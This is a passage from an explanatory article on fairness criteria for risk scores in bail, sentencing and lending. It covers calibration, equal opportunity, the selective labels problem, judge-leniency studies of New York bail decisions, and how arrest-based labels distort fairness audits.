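These scores are calibrated. A judge who releases everyone with a score above 60% releases 75% of non-reoffenders and 25% of reoffenders in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. This does not contradict the theorem, because non-reoffenders still have an average score of 83.5% in group A and 62.5% in group B.

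Whether the method works depends on the cut-off. With these scores, a judge with a cut-off of 50% would release everyone in group A, and a judge with a cut-off of 80% would release nobody in group B. For the method to work, the share of non-reoffenders must be at or above the cut-off among the people released from each group and below it among the people detained. Better data make this condition easier to meet.

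Reich and Vijaykumar's method eliminated the racial gaps in error rates in the Broward County data while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested equal opportunity on a US household survey, where the good outcome was paying rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate scores gave true positive rates of 80% for people with more education and 66% for people with less. Equalizing the rates at 73% raised a hypothetical lender's losses by about 3%, and also requiring calibrated scores did not raise them further.

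The method usually changes some scores at random, and it deliberately discards information. In the court example, group A's defendants may have had many different risk levels before the court reduced those levels to two.

### The price of equal average scores

Judges often see the score itself, so a court may care about average scores as well as which side of a cut-off people fall on. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibrated scores, if informative enough, can have equal averages across groups either for non-reoffenders or for reoffenders, but not for both when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

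Suppose the court wants non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and it cannot improve its predictions for group B. It can lower group A's average by choosing some of A's members at random and replacing their scores with A's base rate. The scores remain calibrated. If $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two averages and $\pi_A$ is group A's base rate, the share of A's members whose information the court must withhold is

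$$\alpha = \frac{y_A - y_B}{y_A - \pi_A}$$

If non-reoffenders averaged 83.5% in A and 82% in B, the court would have to replace the scores of 43% of A's defendants with 80% to close the gap of 1.5 percentage points. Those defendants would lose their individual assessments, and nobody in B would get a better score.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors, given the predictions available. They were unhappy with the solution because it only makes predictions worse for one group and ignores the information of people chosen at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes avoiding this randomness by varying how much information the decision maker collects about each group. That method also equalizes only one type of error while keeping the scores calibrated.

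Sometimes withholding information cannot close the gap. With the two-value scores above, B's non-reoffenders average 62.5%, while A's would still average 80% even if the court withheld information about everyone in A.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS, and ProPublica's counts suggest why. A score with no individual information would give every white defendant the share of all white defendants who did not reoffend, so white non-reoffenders would average 61%. If each Black defendant's score were the share of Black defendants in the same band (low, or medium and high) who did not reoffend, Black non-reoffenders would average only 52%. The full ten-point scale contains more information than these two bands, but evidently not enough to close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that better predictions for Black defendants would be the most useful change.

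Withholding information can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending, in a place where 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend. The court uses prior arrests and other facts to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but it gives every white defendant a score of 20%. It then detains some Black defendants and no white ones, even though the cut-off is the same for both. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss the discrimination, because the scores are calibrated for both races.

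### What equal opportunity might cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much violent crime would increase if a court had to satisfy a fairness criterion. One criterion, which they call "predictive equality", requires equal detention rates across groups among people who would not commit a violent crime. This is equal opportunity if not committing a violent crime is the good label and release is the benefit.

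To prevent as much violent crime as possible with a given number of detentions, a court should use one risk cut-off for everyone. If it must also satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity, the best rule generally has a different cut-off for each group.

They then used the Broward County records of 3,377 Black and white defendants. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share who had medium or high COMPAS scores. They chose the cut-offs on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

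The single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who committed no violent crime, it released 68% of Black defendants and 86% of white defendants, an 18-percentage-point gap in conditional benefit. The table compares this rule with the best rule under each criterion.

| Criterion | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
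|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal opportunity | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants under any of these rules. To satisfy equal opportunity, it would release 42 people whom the single cut-off would detain, and detain 42 lower-risk people in their place.

The 7% increase is relative to a fairly low rate of violent crime. In ProPublica's sample of 4,020 defendants of all races, 652 (16%) were arrested for a violent crime within two years. If the rate was similar in the smaller sample, the increase amounts to at most about one more violent reoffender for every 100 defendants. That is still a serious harm, and the victims might belong to the same communities as the defendants the criterion is meant to help.

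The estimate also depends on keeping the number of detentions fixed. A court could close the gap by releasing more Black defendants without detaining anyone new, which would mean more crime but fewer people in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that all detentions are too. They acknowledge that jailing a child's only caretaker may do more harm than jailing someone without children.

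Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem has an exception for groups with equal base rates, but even then a court that used its most accurate risk estimates and one cut-off could violate equal opportunity. In one simulation, two groups had the same average risk, but one group's risks were more spread out. A single cut-off then led to more detentions in that group, including more detentions of people who would not have reoffended.

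Separate cut-offs by race may also be unlawful in the United States. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. They suggest that a court could keep a single cut-off and collect better data, raise the risk level at which it detains people of any race, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. These changes would reduce the number of people harmed by mistakes, though they might not equalize the rates.

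### A newer tool in federal prisons

Official reviews of risk tools test for racial differences, but a finding about prediction does not settle whether non-reoffenders are treated equally. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and adopted version 1.3, the current version as of the reviews, in April 2022. In the fourth official review, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the Department of Justice reports that its two previous reviews found strong predictions of recidivism in all five racial and ethnic groups examined, but also evidence of "differential prediction" by race and ethnicity.

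Differential prediction means that the relationship between scores and reoffending differs between groups. Testing for it addresses Northpointe's question about COMPAS, whether a score means the same thing for everyone. To answer ProPublica's question, a reviewer would need to count how many of the prisoners in each group who did not reoffend after release PATTERN had classified as low risk.

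## How can the benefit to non-offending defendants be measured when jailed defendants' outcomes are never seen?

The federal prisoners whom PATTERN scores eventually go home, so reviewers can find out which of them reoffend. A bail court cannot find out what the defendants it jails until trial would have done if released. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends, and defendants who would commit none if released have the good label. From its records, the court can count the released defendants with the good label, who are the numerator of the conditional group benefit. It cannot count the denominator, which is all defendants with the good label, including those in jail. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to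 evaluating a new decision system with data from the system it is meant to improve.

### The range that the records allow

Suppose a judge handles 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 560 commit no misconduct. Nobody knows what the 300 jailed defendants would have done if released. If all 300 would have committed no misconduct, the judge released 560 of 860 non-offenders, or 65%. If all 300 would have committed misconduct, the judge released 560 of 560, or 100%. The records are equally consistent with every possible rate between those two.

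Two shortcuts produce the two ends of this range. A database with a column for misconduct will have a zero for every jailed defendant, so an analyst who treats those zeros as observed outcomes counts all 300 as non-offenders and gets 65%. Dropping the jailed defendants instead gives 100%, the same result a lender gets when it uses only its own loan book.

The uncertainty is worse when we compare groups. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Of those released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct. These figures imply that the conditional benefit was at least 71% for white defendants and at least 60% for Black defendants, and could have been as high as 100% for either group. White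 non-offenders might have been 40 percentage points more likely to be released than Black non-offenders, or 29 points less likely.

### What a lenient judge reveals

To narrow the range, we need some information about jailed defendants, which differences between judges can provide. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a strict judge and a lenient judge see the same mix of defendants, and the lenient judge releases some people like those the strict judge jails.

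Suppose the judge in the example has a more lenient colleague, who releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, 680 of whom commit no misconduct. The other 100 might or might not have committed misconduct if released, so between 680 and 780 of the lenient judge's defendants would commit none if all were released. The strict judge's defendants come from the same pool, so the same range applies to them, apart from chance differences. The strict judge's conditional benefit is then between 72% (560 of 780) and 82% (560 of 680).

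*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in judges' leniency to test whether an algorithm could choose whom to jail better than judges do. The basic comparison starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released. The algorithm jails the 200 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 700 released, as many as the strict judge released. The records contain outcomes for all 700. Of the strict judge's 700, 140 committed misconduct, so the algorithm does better if fewer than 140 of its 700 did.

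This test can only simulate jailing more people, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge detained. To simulate a policy for all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate some of the missing outcomes using the outcomes of released people with similar records. In one such simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

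Those estimates are too optimistic if judges had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for jailing people whose records suggest low risk. Under worst-case assumptions about these people, the reductions are 14.4% in crime or 18.5% in jailing. The algorithm therefore seems to do better than the judges even if the judges knew a good deal that isn't in the data.

The second version of the policy would release more people with no more misconduct, so it would have to release more non-offenders. This would raise the conditional benefit for defendants as a whole, but not necessarily equally for each race. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the gains are possible while also reducing racial disparities, but they measured disparities by the racial makeup of the jail population, which does not test equal opportunity.

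### Measuring the racial gap in New York

Arnold and colleagues used the same kind of variation to test whether white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct had the same chance of release. They needed the judges to be assigned similar defendants. They also needed an estimate of how many defendants of each race would commit misconduct if all were released, and a way to use that estimate to correct the release rates.

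New York assigns bail judges to day and night shifts on a rotating calendar. Defendants usually see a judge soon after their arrest, and a coordinator spreads the cases across the open courtrooms, so the police, lawyers and defendants can hardly predict who will preside. The study covered 268 judges and adjusted for courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. In a statistical test, the defendants assigned to lenient judges did not differ significantly from those assigned to stricter ones, although for Black defendants the result was not far from significance (p = 0.10).

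If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated. For each race, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fitted a curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

We can do the same with the two judges in the example. Among the people they released, the misconduct rate was 20% for the strict judge (140 of 700) and 24.4% for the lenient judge (220 of 900). Extending a straight line through those points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 26.7% if everyone were released. About 733 of every 1,000 defendants would then commit no misconduct. The strict judge released 560 of them, so that judge's conditional benefit is about 76%.

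The last step is to rescale the release rates. If $\pi_r$ is the base rate for race $r$, the rates for judge $j$ are

$$\text{TPR}_{jr} = \frac{\Pr(\text{released, no misconduct} \mid j, r)}{\pi_r}, \qquad \text{FPR}_{jr} = \frac{\Pr(\text{released, misconduct} \mid j, r)}{1-\pi_r}$$

Both numerators come from the court's records. Random assignment means that the same two base rates, one for each race, apply to every judge. Arnold and colleagues then average the racial gaps in the two rates:

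$$\Delta_j = \pi\,(\text{TPR}_{j,\text{white}} - \text{TPR}_{j,\text{Black}}) + (1-\pi)\,(\text{FPR}_{j,\text{white}} - \text{FPR}_{j,\text{Black}})$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate for all defendants together. (They code misconduct as 1, so the formulas here use the opposite label.)

After adjustment for courtroom and time, white defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants. On the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points remained among defendants with the same misconduct potential. The other 2.6 points came from the difference in base rates, similar to the base-rate term in Rivas and Frank's decomposition.

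The 4.2-point figure also averages in defendants who would commit misconduct, so it is not the gap in conditional benefit. We can estimate that gap by dividing the citywide release figures by each set of base rates. These estimates are approximate because they don't adjust for courtroom and time.

| Curve used to extrapolate | Base rate (white, Black) | TPR (white, Black) | Gap in TPR | Average gap reported |
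|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 66.2%, 60.0% | 85%, 77% | 8 points | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 68.1%, 60.6% | 83%, 77% | 6 points | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 65.4%, 56.4% | 86%, 82% | 4 points | 4.2 points |

The study's preferred curve is the local linear one, which gives the most weight to judges with release rates close to 100%. All three curves imply that white non-offenders were more likely to be released than Black non-offenders. But the gap is about twice as large with the straight line as with the local linear curve, so the direction of the equal-opportunity gap is much more certain than its size. Arnold and colleagues likewise found positive gaps among both non-offenders and offenders with every curve, but describe these estimates as imprecise.

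The gap varied widely between judges. An estimated 87% of them favored white defendants, and the gap was smaller among newly appointed judges, more lenient judges and judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants. It also varied by charge, from 1.0 point for property offenses to 10.7 points for violent offenses, though the second figure is imprecise. The city's judges could have closed the average gap by releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

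The measured gap also depends on how defendants are grouped. The study's main comparison counts Hispanic defendants as white or Black according to their recorded race. When Arnold and colleagues instead compared non-Hispanic white defendants with all Black or Hispanic defendants, the average gap was 11.2 points.

### Why the study does not control for criminal history

A more familiar test for discrimination compares defendants with similar charges and criminal records. When Arnold and colleagues added these controls, the 4.2-point gap shrank by 0.7 points. They think the smaller gap is misleading, because judges' use of criminal history may contribute to the disparity.

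Suppose a judge jails everyone with a certain old conviction, even though it does little to predict misconduct. If Black defendants are more likely to have that conviction, Black non-offenders will be jailed more often. Comparing defendants with the same misconduct potential will reveal this disparity, but controlling for old convictions will hide it, because the judge treats everyone with the conviction alike.

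Arnold and colleagues call this conditional gap "disparate impact", a phrase other researchers often use for the unconditional gap, which in New York was 6.8 points after the adjustment for courtroom and time. They base this usage on their reading of the legal defense of a legitimate purpose. A bail judge's legitimate aim is to prevent misconduct, so they argue that the right comparison is between people with equal potential for misconduct. They add that evidence of such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case, but perhaps not sufficient.

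### How much depends on the fitted curve?

The weakest step in the method is the extrapolation to a hypothetical judge. Arnold and colleagues tested it on the misconduct rate predicted from each defendant's charges and record, which they could calculate for everyone. Their curves came close to the known average of these predictions. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out errors from something only the judges could see.

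They also worked out how wrong the estimates would have to be to overturn the result. If 34.6% of white defendants would commit misconduct, as the local linear curve implies, the average gap would disappear only if the rate for Black defendants were 51.6%. That 17-percentage-point difference is almost twice the 9 points they estimated.

The records of lenient judges also give bounds without a curve, as in the example with two judges. The average gap was between 2 and 9 points based on judges who released 80% of defendants, and between 4 and 7 points based on judges who released 90%.

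In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) reanalyzed aggregate data from the New York study without choosing a curve. Each judge's records give a range for the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released, and because the judges see similar defendants, the true share must lie in all of those ranges. The resulting bounds on the racial gap are only moderately wider than the range of the 2022 estimates, and the confidence interval excludes zero. The finding that New York judges treated Black defendants worse than white defendants with the same misconduct potential therefore does not depend on the shape of the curve.

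The reanalysis still assumes that the court assigns judges effectively at random and that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. The second assumption would fail if, for example, some judges set release conditions that made people more likely to return to court.

Many studies of judges add a third assumption, *monotonicity*, that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. This is often implausible, because judges may disagree about both who is dangerous and how much danger to accept, and statistical tests frequently reject it. Neither the main estimates in the 2022 study nor the 2026 bounds rely on it. Kolesár and colleagues prove that assuming it would not tighten the bounds here, because it is already known that a defendant would commit no pretrial misconduct if jailed.

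Predicting the effects of a reform is harder than measuring the existing gap. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the stricter 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. Without further assumptions, they could learn nothing from the data about how many of the newly released people would commit misconduct, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge had released before. To get an informative answer, they had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, using data from panels in which several judges rule on the same case.

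### Why the gap exists, and what quotas would do

Arnold and colleagues also built a model in which a judge sees an imperfect signal of each defendant's risk and releases people whose estimated risk is below a cut-off. This analysis depends on assumptions about how judges think, while the measurement of the gap does not.

In the model, white defendants at the cut-off for release had a 65.1% chance of misconduct, compared with 57.6% for Black defendants. Judges therefore applied a stricter cut-off to Black defendants, although the standard error is about half the size of the difference. Black defendants' higher average risk also widened the gap in release rates. Their less precise risk signals narrowed it, because judges rely more on a group's average risk when signals are imprecise, and that average was low enough for release.

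Because the gap has several causes, applying one cut-off to both races would not equalize treatment. In the model, the average gap is 4.7 points in favor of white defendants. If judges removed the difference in cut-offs, the gap would instead favor Black defendants, by 4.2 points if judges did it by releasing more Black defendants and by 0.6 points if they did it by releasing fewer white defendants.

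Arnold and colleagues then simulated release quotas for each race, leaving aside whether such quotas would be legal. Quotas based on the estimated conditional gap removed the average disparity when applied to every judge. Applying them only to the 20% of judges with the largest estimated gaps reduced the disparity by 36%.

Quotas that equalized raw release rates overcorrected, leaving white defendants between 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A city that cannot estimate the conditional gap might still use raw release rates to identify the judges with the largest disparities, since the two measures were highly correlated.

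### When there are no outcomes at all

Data from some courts include even less information than New York's. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, studied 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. Their data included each defendant's characteristics, the judge's decision, and the recommendation of a risk tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, but not what any of the defendants did after the initial arrest.

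In the statistical model, the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision are two imperfect measures of an outcome that nobody observed. One part of the model relates risk factors, such as past arrests, to that hidden outcome. A second part describes how often the tool makes each kind of mistake, and a third describes how often judges do, given the tool's recommendation. The error rates can differ by race. The estimates are the combination of hidden outcomes and error rates that best explains the recommendations and decisions in the data.

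The tool recommended detention for 13% of defendants, but judges detained 52%. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues estimate that judges detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants who would have neither reoffended nor missed court. That puts the conditional benefit, the share of these defendants who were released, at about 60% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants, a gap of almost 12 points. Overall release rates were 55.0% and 40.5%, a gap of 14.5 points.

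These estimates deserve much less confidence than the New York ones. New York's records show what released defendants did, which limits how much a wrong assumption can distort the result. In Virginia, the model's hidden outcome is whatever best fits the pattern of recommendations and decisions, and it can't be checked against recorded arrests or missed hearings. If the tool and the judges make the same errors about who is risky, the model may treat those errors as correct. The study is useful mainly for getting a first estimate where no better data exist.

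### Building an algorithm from selected records

An algorithm trained on a court's past cases learns only from the outcomes of people whom judges released. If judges released only the most reassuring people with long criminal records, for example, the algorithm may underestimate the risk of releasing others with long records.

A 2025 paper on building algorithms from selected data, by the same economists as the New York study, addresses this problem. It shows that an algorithm treats races unequally when its inputs differ systematically between people of different races who have the same potential outcome. The method uses the random assignment of judges to estimate those differences, then removes them from the inputs. With the New York data, the resulting algorithms eliminated the conditional gap and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes.

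Many lenders and employers have nothing like New York's rotating judges, and have to fall back on predicted labels for the people they refuse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, derived a formula for how errors in those predictions affect the measured true positive rate:

$$\text{observed TPR} = \text{true TPR} \times \left(1 - \frac{r\,\varepsilon}{\tilde{\varphi}}\right)$$

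Here $r$ is the share of the group that the decision maker refuses, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the predicted labels among those people (predicted minus actual). $\tilde{\varphi}$ is the share of the whole group with a good label after the model's predictions replace the missing labels. If the model predicts too few good labels among the people refused, $\varepsilon$ is negative and the observed rate is too high.

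A model that underestimates the number of jailed non-reoffenders in one group can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a court releases 600 of the 800 non-reoffenders in group A (75%) but only 330 of the 500 in group B (66%). The court does not know how many non-reoffenders it jailed, so it uses a model to estimate the number. The estimate is correct for group A (200) but too low for group B (110 instead of 170). The court then calculates group B's release rate as 330 out of 440, which is also 75%, and concludes that it satisfies equal opportunity.

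In the formula, $r\varepsilon$ is −0.06 for group B, because the model misses 60 non-reoffenders per 1,000 defendants, and $\tilde{\varphi}$ is 0.44. The formula therefore multiplies the true rate of 66% by about 1.14. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the observed gap may do so by exploiting such errors, without treating the groups more equally.

They derive conditions that guarantee a small true gap. Suppose a court wants the true gap to be at most 10 points, and the fraction $r\varepsilon/\tilde{\varphi}$ is 0.2 in the group where it is largest. The conditions guarantee this if the observed gap is at most 4 points and the fraction differs between the groups by at most 0.04. Keeping the observed gap below 10 points would not be enough to guarantee it.

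The court cannot check these conditions directly, because $\varepsilon$ depends on labels it never sees. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the error from people whom earlier versions of the policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the people now refused. This requires earlier versions to have accepted some such people, so their algorithm includes an incentive to approve them occasionally. In partly simulated environments where decisions also changed people's later characteristics, the algorithm was about as fair as one given every true label.

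The reweighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to the true label. This holds by design when an algorithm uses only those characteristics, but it may fail when a judge also considers a defendant's demeanor in court. The method is therefore better suited to a lender's automated approvals than to judges' past decisions.

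## What does each definition assume about how the labels were made?

Even if a court had a recorded outcome for every defendant, including those it jailed, some of those outcomes could be wrong. Police sometimes arrest people who did nothing, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. These errors affect equal opportunity and demographic parity differently, because only equal opportunity uses the label.

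### What each definition takes for granted

An auditor who reports that 75% of the non-reoffenders in each group went free assumes that the records correctly identify the non-reoffenders. The auditor also assumes that reoffending is the right basis for the decision, and therefore that a gap in release rates is acceptable if it comes from a gap in reoffending.

Demographic parity makes neither assumption. But its defenders still have to explain why a court should release the same share of each group. When the records show different base rates, they usually argue either that the difference is false, perhaps because police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, or that it is real but comes from an injustice the court should not pass on. Someone who rejects both claims will find equal release rates hard to justify.

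In their paper on disparate mistreatment, Zafar and colleagues find equal selection rates most appealing when the labels are past human decisions that nobody can check, as when an employer trains a model on its managers' old hiring choices. When the label shows whether a decision was correct, they prefer equal error rates, because real differences in qualifications can then justify unequal selection rates. They warn that forcing equal selection rates in that case risks discriminating against qualified candidates.

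A label that records whether a loan officer approved an application may reflect the officer's prejudice, while one that records whether the borrower repaid is much closer to a fact. Rearrest is harder to classify because it depends on both what the person did and what the police did. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that choosing which outcome to use requires close knowledge of the field.

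### Two assumptions about recorded differences

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named the two main positions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains what a decision maker would like to know, from the *observed space*, which contains what it can measure. For example, a college may want students with perseverance but have only applicants' answers to a survey about it.

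The first position, "what you see is what you get", assumes that the measurements are close to the truth. The second, "we're all equal", assumes that the groups are nearly the same in the trait the decision maker wants to measure, whatever the measurements show. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two positions contradict each other when the recorded labels differ by group.

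Friedler and colleagues say "we're all equal" can be read as a factual claim that the groups do not differ, or as a moral claim that the decision maker should treat them as equal even if they differ for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a perfect survey of crime could refute only the factual claim.

"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" proves that giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination, as the paper defines it, if the assumption that "we're all equal" is true. If the assumption is false, the same policy can discriminate against the group that would perform better, since some of its members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

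Yeom and Tschantz (2018) applied these assumptions to specific fairness criteria in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. They say that a rule *amplifies disparity* if the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in the true outcome. For yes/no decisions, this means

$$|S_A - S_B| > |\pi'_A - \pi'_B|$$

where $S$ is a group's selection rate and $\pi'$ is the share of its members whose actual outcome is good. This share may differ from the recorded base rate $\pi$. They looked for criteria that prevent amplification but still allow a perfectly accurate rule.

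| | If "we're all equal" is true | If "what you see is what you get" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prevents amplification and allows perfect accuracy | Prevents amplification, but rules out perfect accuracy if base rates differ |
| Equalized odds | Can allow amplification | Prevents amplification and allows perfect accuracy |

In the court example, the recorded base rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B. But if the two groups actually reoffend at the same rate, any gap in release rates amplifies disparity. The original policy would then amplify disparity, because it releases 65% of group A and 50% of group B, even though it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels.

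Yeom and Tschantz proved their result for equalized odds, and it does not extend to equal opportunity alone. Suppose the labels are correct and the court releases 75% of the non-reoffenders in each group, plus every reoffender in A and none in B. This policy satisfies equal opportunity and releases 80% of A and 37.5% of B. The gap in release rates is 42.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 30-point gap in reoffending rates.

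Many people would accept neither assumption in full, and Yeom and Tschantz therefore also consider cases in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded gap is real. A rule then avoids amplification if

$$|S_A - S_B| \le \alpha\,|\pi_A - \pi_B|$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives demographic parity, and any rule that satisfies equalized odds passes when $\alpha$ is 1. The original court policy has a 15-point gap in release rates and a 30-point gap in recorded base rates, so it passes if at least half of the recorded gap is real. Two people may disagree about the policy only because they assume different values of $\alpha$, and they cannot determine the right value from the court's records.

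### What wrong labels do to the measured benefit

Under the original policy, the court released 375 of group B's 500 recorded non-reoffenders and 125 of its 500 recorded reoffenders. Suppose 100 of the recorded reoffenders did not actually reoffend, and the court released 25 of those 100. Group B then had 600 non-reoffenders and the court released 400 of them, so the true conditional benefit is 67% instead of the measured 75%. If group A's records are correct, the court appears to satisfy equal opportunity but misses it by 8 percentage points.

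The error is this large because the judge released only 25% of the mislabeled people, the same share as of the other recorded reoffenders. This could happen if living in a heavily patrolled area made people both more likely to be wrongly arrested and more likely to look risky to the judge. If the judge had instead released 75 of the 100 mislabeled people, the true benefit would be 450/600, equal to the measured 75%. The wrong labels would then distort the false positive rate, because the judge would have released only 50 of the 400 actual reoffenders (12.5%), compared with a measured 25%.

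Missed arrests have the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 of group B's 500 recorded non-reoffenders committed a crime but the police never caught them, and that the judge released 25 of these 100. The judge therefore released 350 of the 400 actual non-reoffenders, or 87.5%, so the measured benefit of 75% is too low.

### How well does rearrest measure reoffending?

There is a lot of evidence that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for offenses that officers actively look for, such as drug and traffic offenses. Some researchers therefore prefer to test risk tools on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether those arrests are a reliable measure of offending in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*.

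One study used FBI data on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Overall, 56% of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender.

| Offense | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
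| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but when the two cities are combined, the arrest rates differ by 15 percentage points.

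Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that communities that distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. They cannot tell from their data how much either factor contributes. When they tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with a statistical model, even the direction of the estimate depended on which crimes they included.

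For violent crime, then, the records may miss a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the opposite of what critics of arrest data often expect. But the data include only crimes known to the police, and a national survey found that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The data also cannot identify wrongful arrests, and they count most Hispanic people as white. Because they measure arrests per crime rather than per person, they do not show how likely a repeat offender is to be arrested within two years.

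To see how such arrest rates could affect a fairness audit, suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups would commit one assault if released, and that the court releases 75% of non-offenders and 25% of offenders in both groups. If police would catch 57% of the offenders in one group and 43% in the other, the records would count 172 offenders in the first group and 228 in the second as non-offenders. The measured conditional benefit would be 64% in the first group (493 of 772) and 61% in the second (507 of 828), although the true figure is 75% in both. With these numbers, missed arrests lower both measured benefits by more than 10 points but create a false gap of less than 3 points between the groups.

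Wrong labels also weaken one of the main arguments for equal opportunity, that it encourages decision makers to find better predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding information can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. (They use "label bias" for any error in measuring the outcome, whether or not it differs by group.)

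Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, and so may be less likely to offend again. But a model trained on arrests will give them a higher risk score, because police there are more likely to arrest them again. In general, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a piece of information if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded label but a lower chance of the true outcome, or the reverse.

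They tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. The data included real rearrests but not undetected crimes, so they simulated future offenses with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{offense}) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\Big(-1 - \tfrac{\text{age}}{100} + \tfrac{\text{past arrests}}{2} + \rho Z\Big)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number into a probability, and $Z$ is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise. The number $\rho$ is the assumed link between the area and offending. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on age, past arrests and area. When $\rho$ was negative, the model without the area predicted the simulated offenses better, and when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive, the model with the area did. The experiment cannot show which value of $\rho$ is realistic.

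Their second example, from health care, is stronger evidence because its data contain both the recorded label and a better one. Hospitals often use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although the real concern is how sick the patients will be. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained models to predict costs and checked how many of the chosen patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. A model that ignored past costs and demographics found more of these patients than a model that used all the available information, and it chose more Black patients. The data were an artificial copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy.

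### Can a fairness constraint correct biased labels?

A fairness constraint usually makes a rule less accurate on the labels in the data. If those labels are wrong, the constraint may make the rule more accurate on the true labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, enforcing equal opportunity on biased data produces the rule that is most accurate on the true labels.

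Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, half of the applicants look strong on paper, and 80% of them would repay. The other half look weak, and 20% of them would repay. The most accurate rule approves the strong applicants in both groups.

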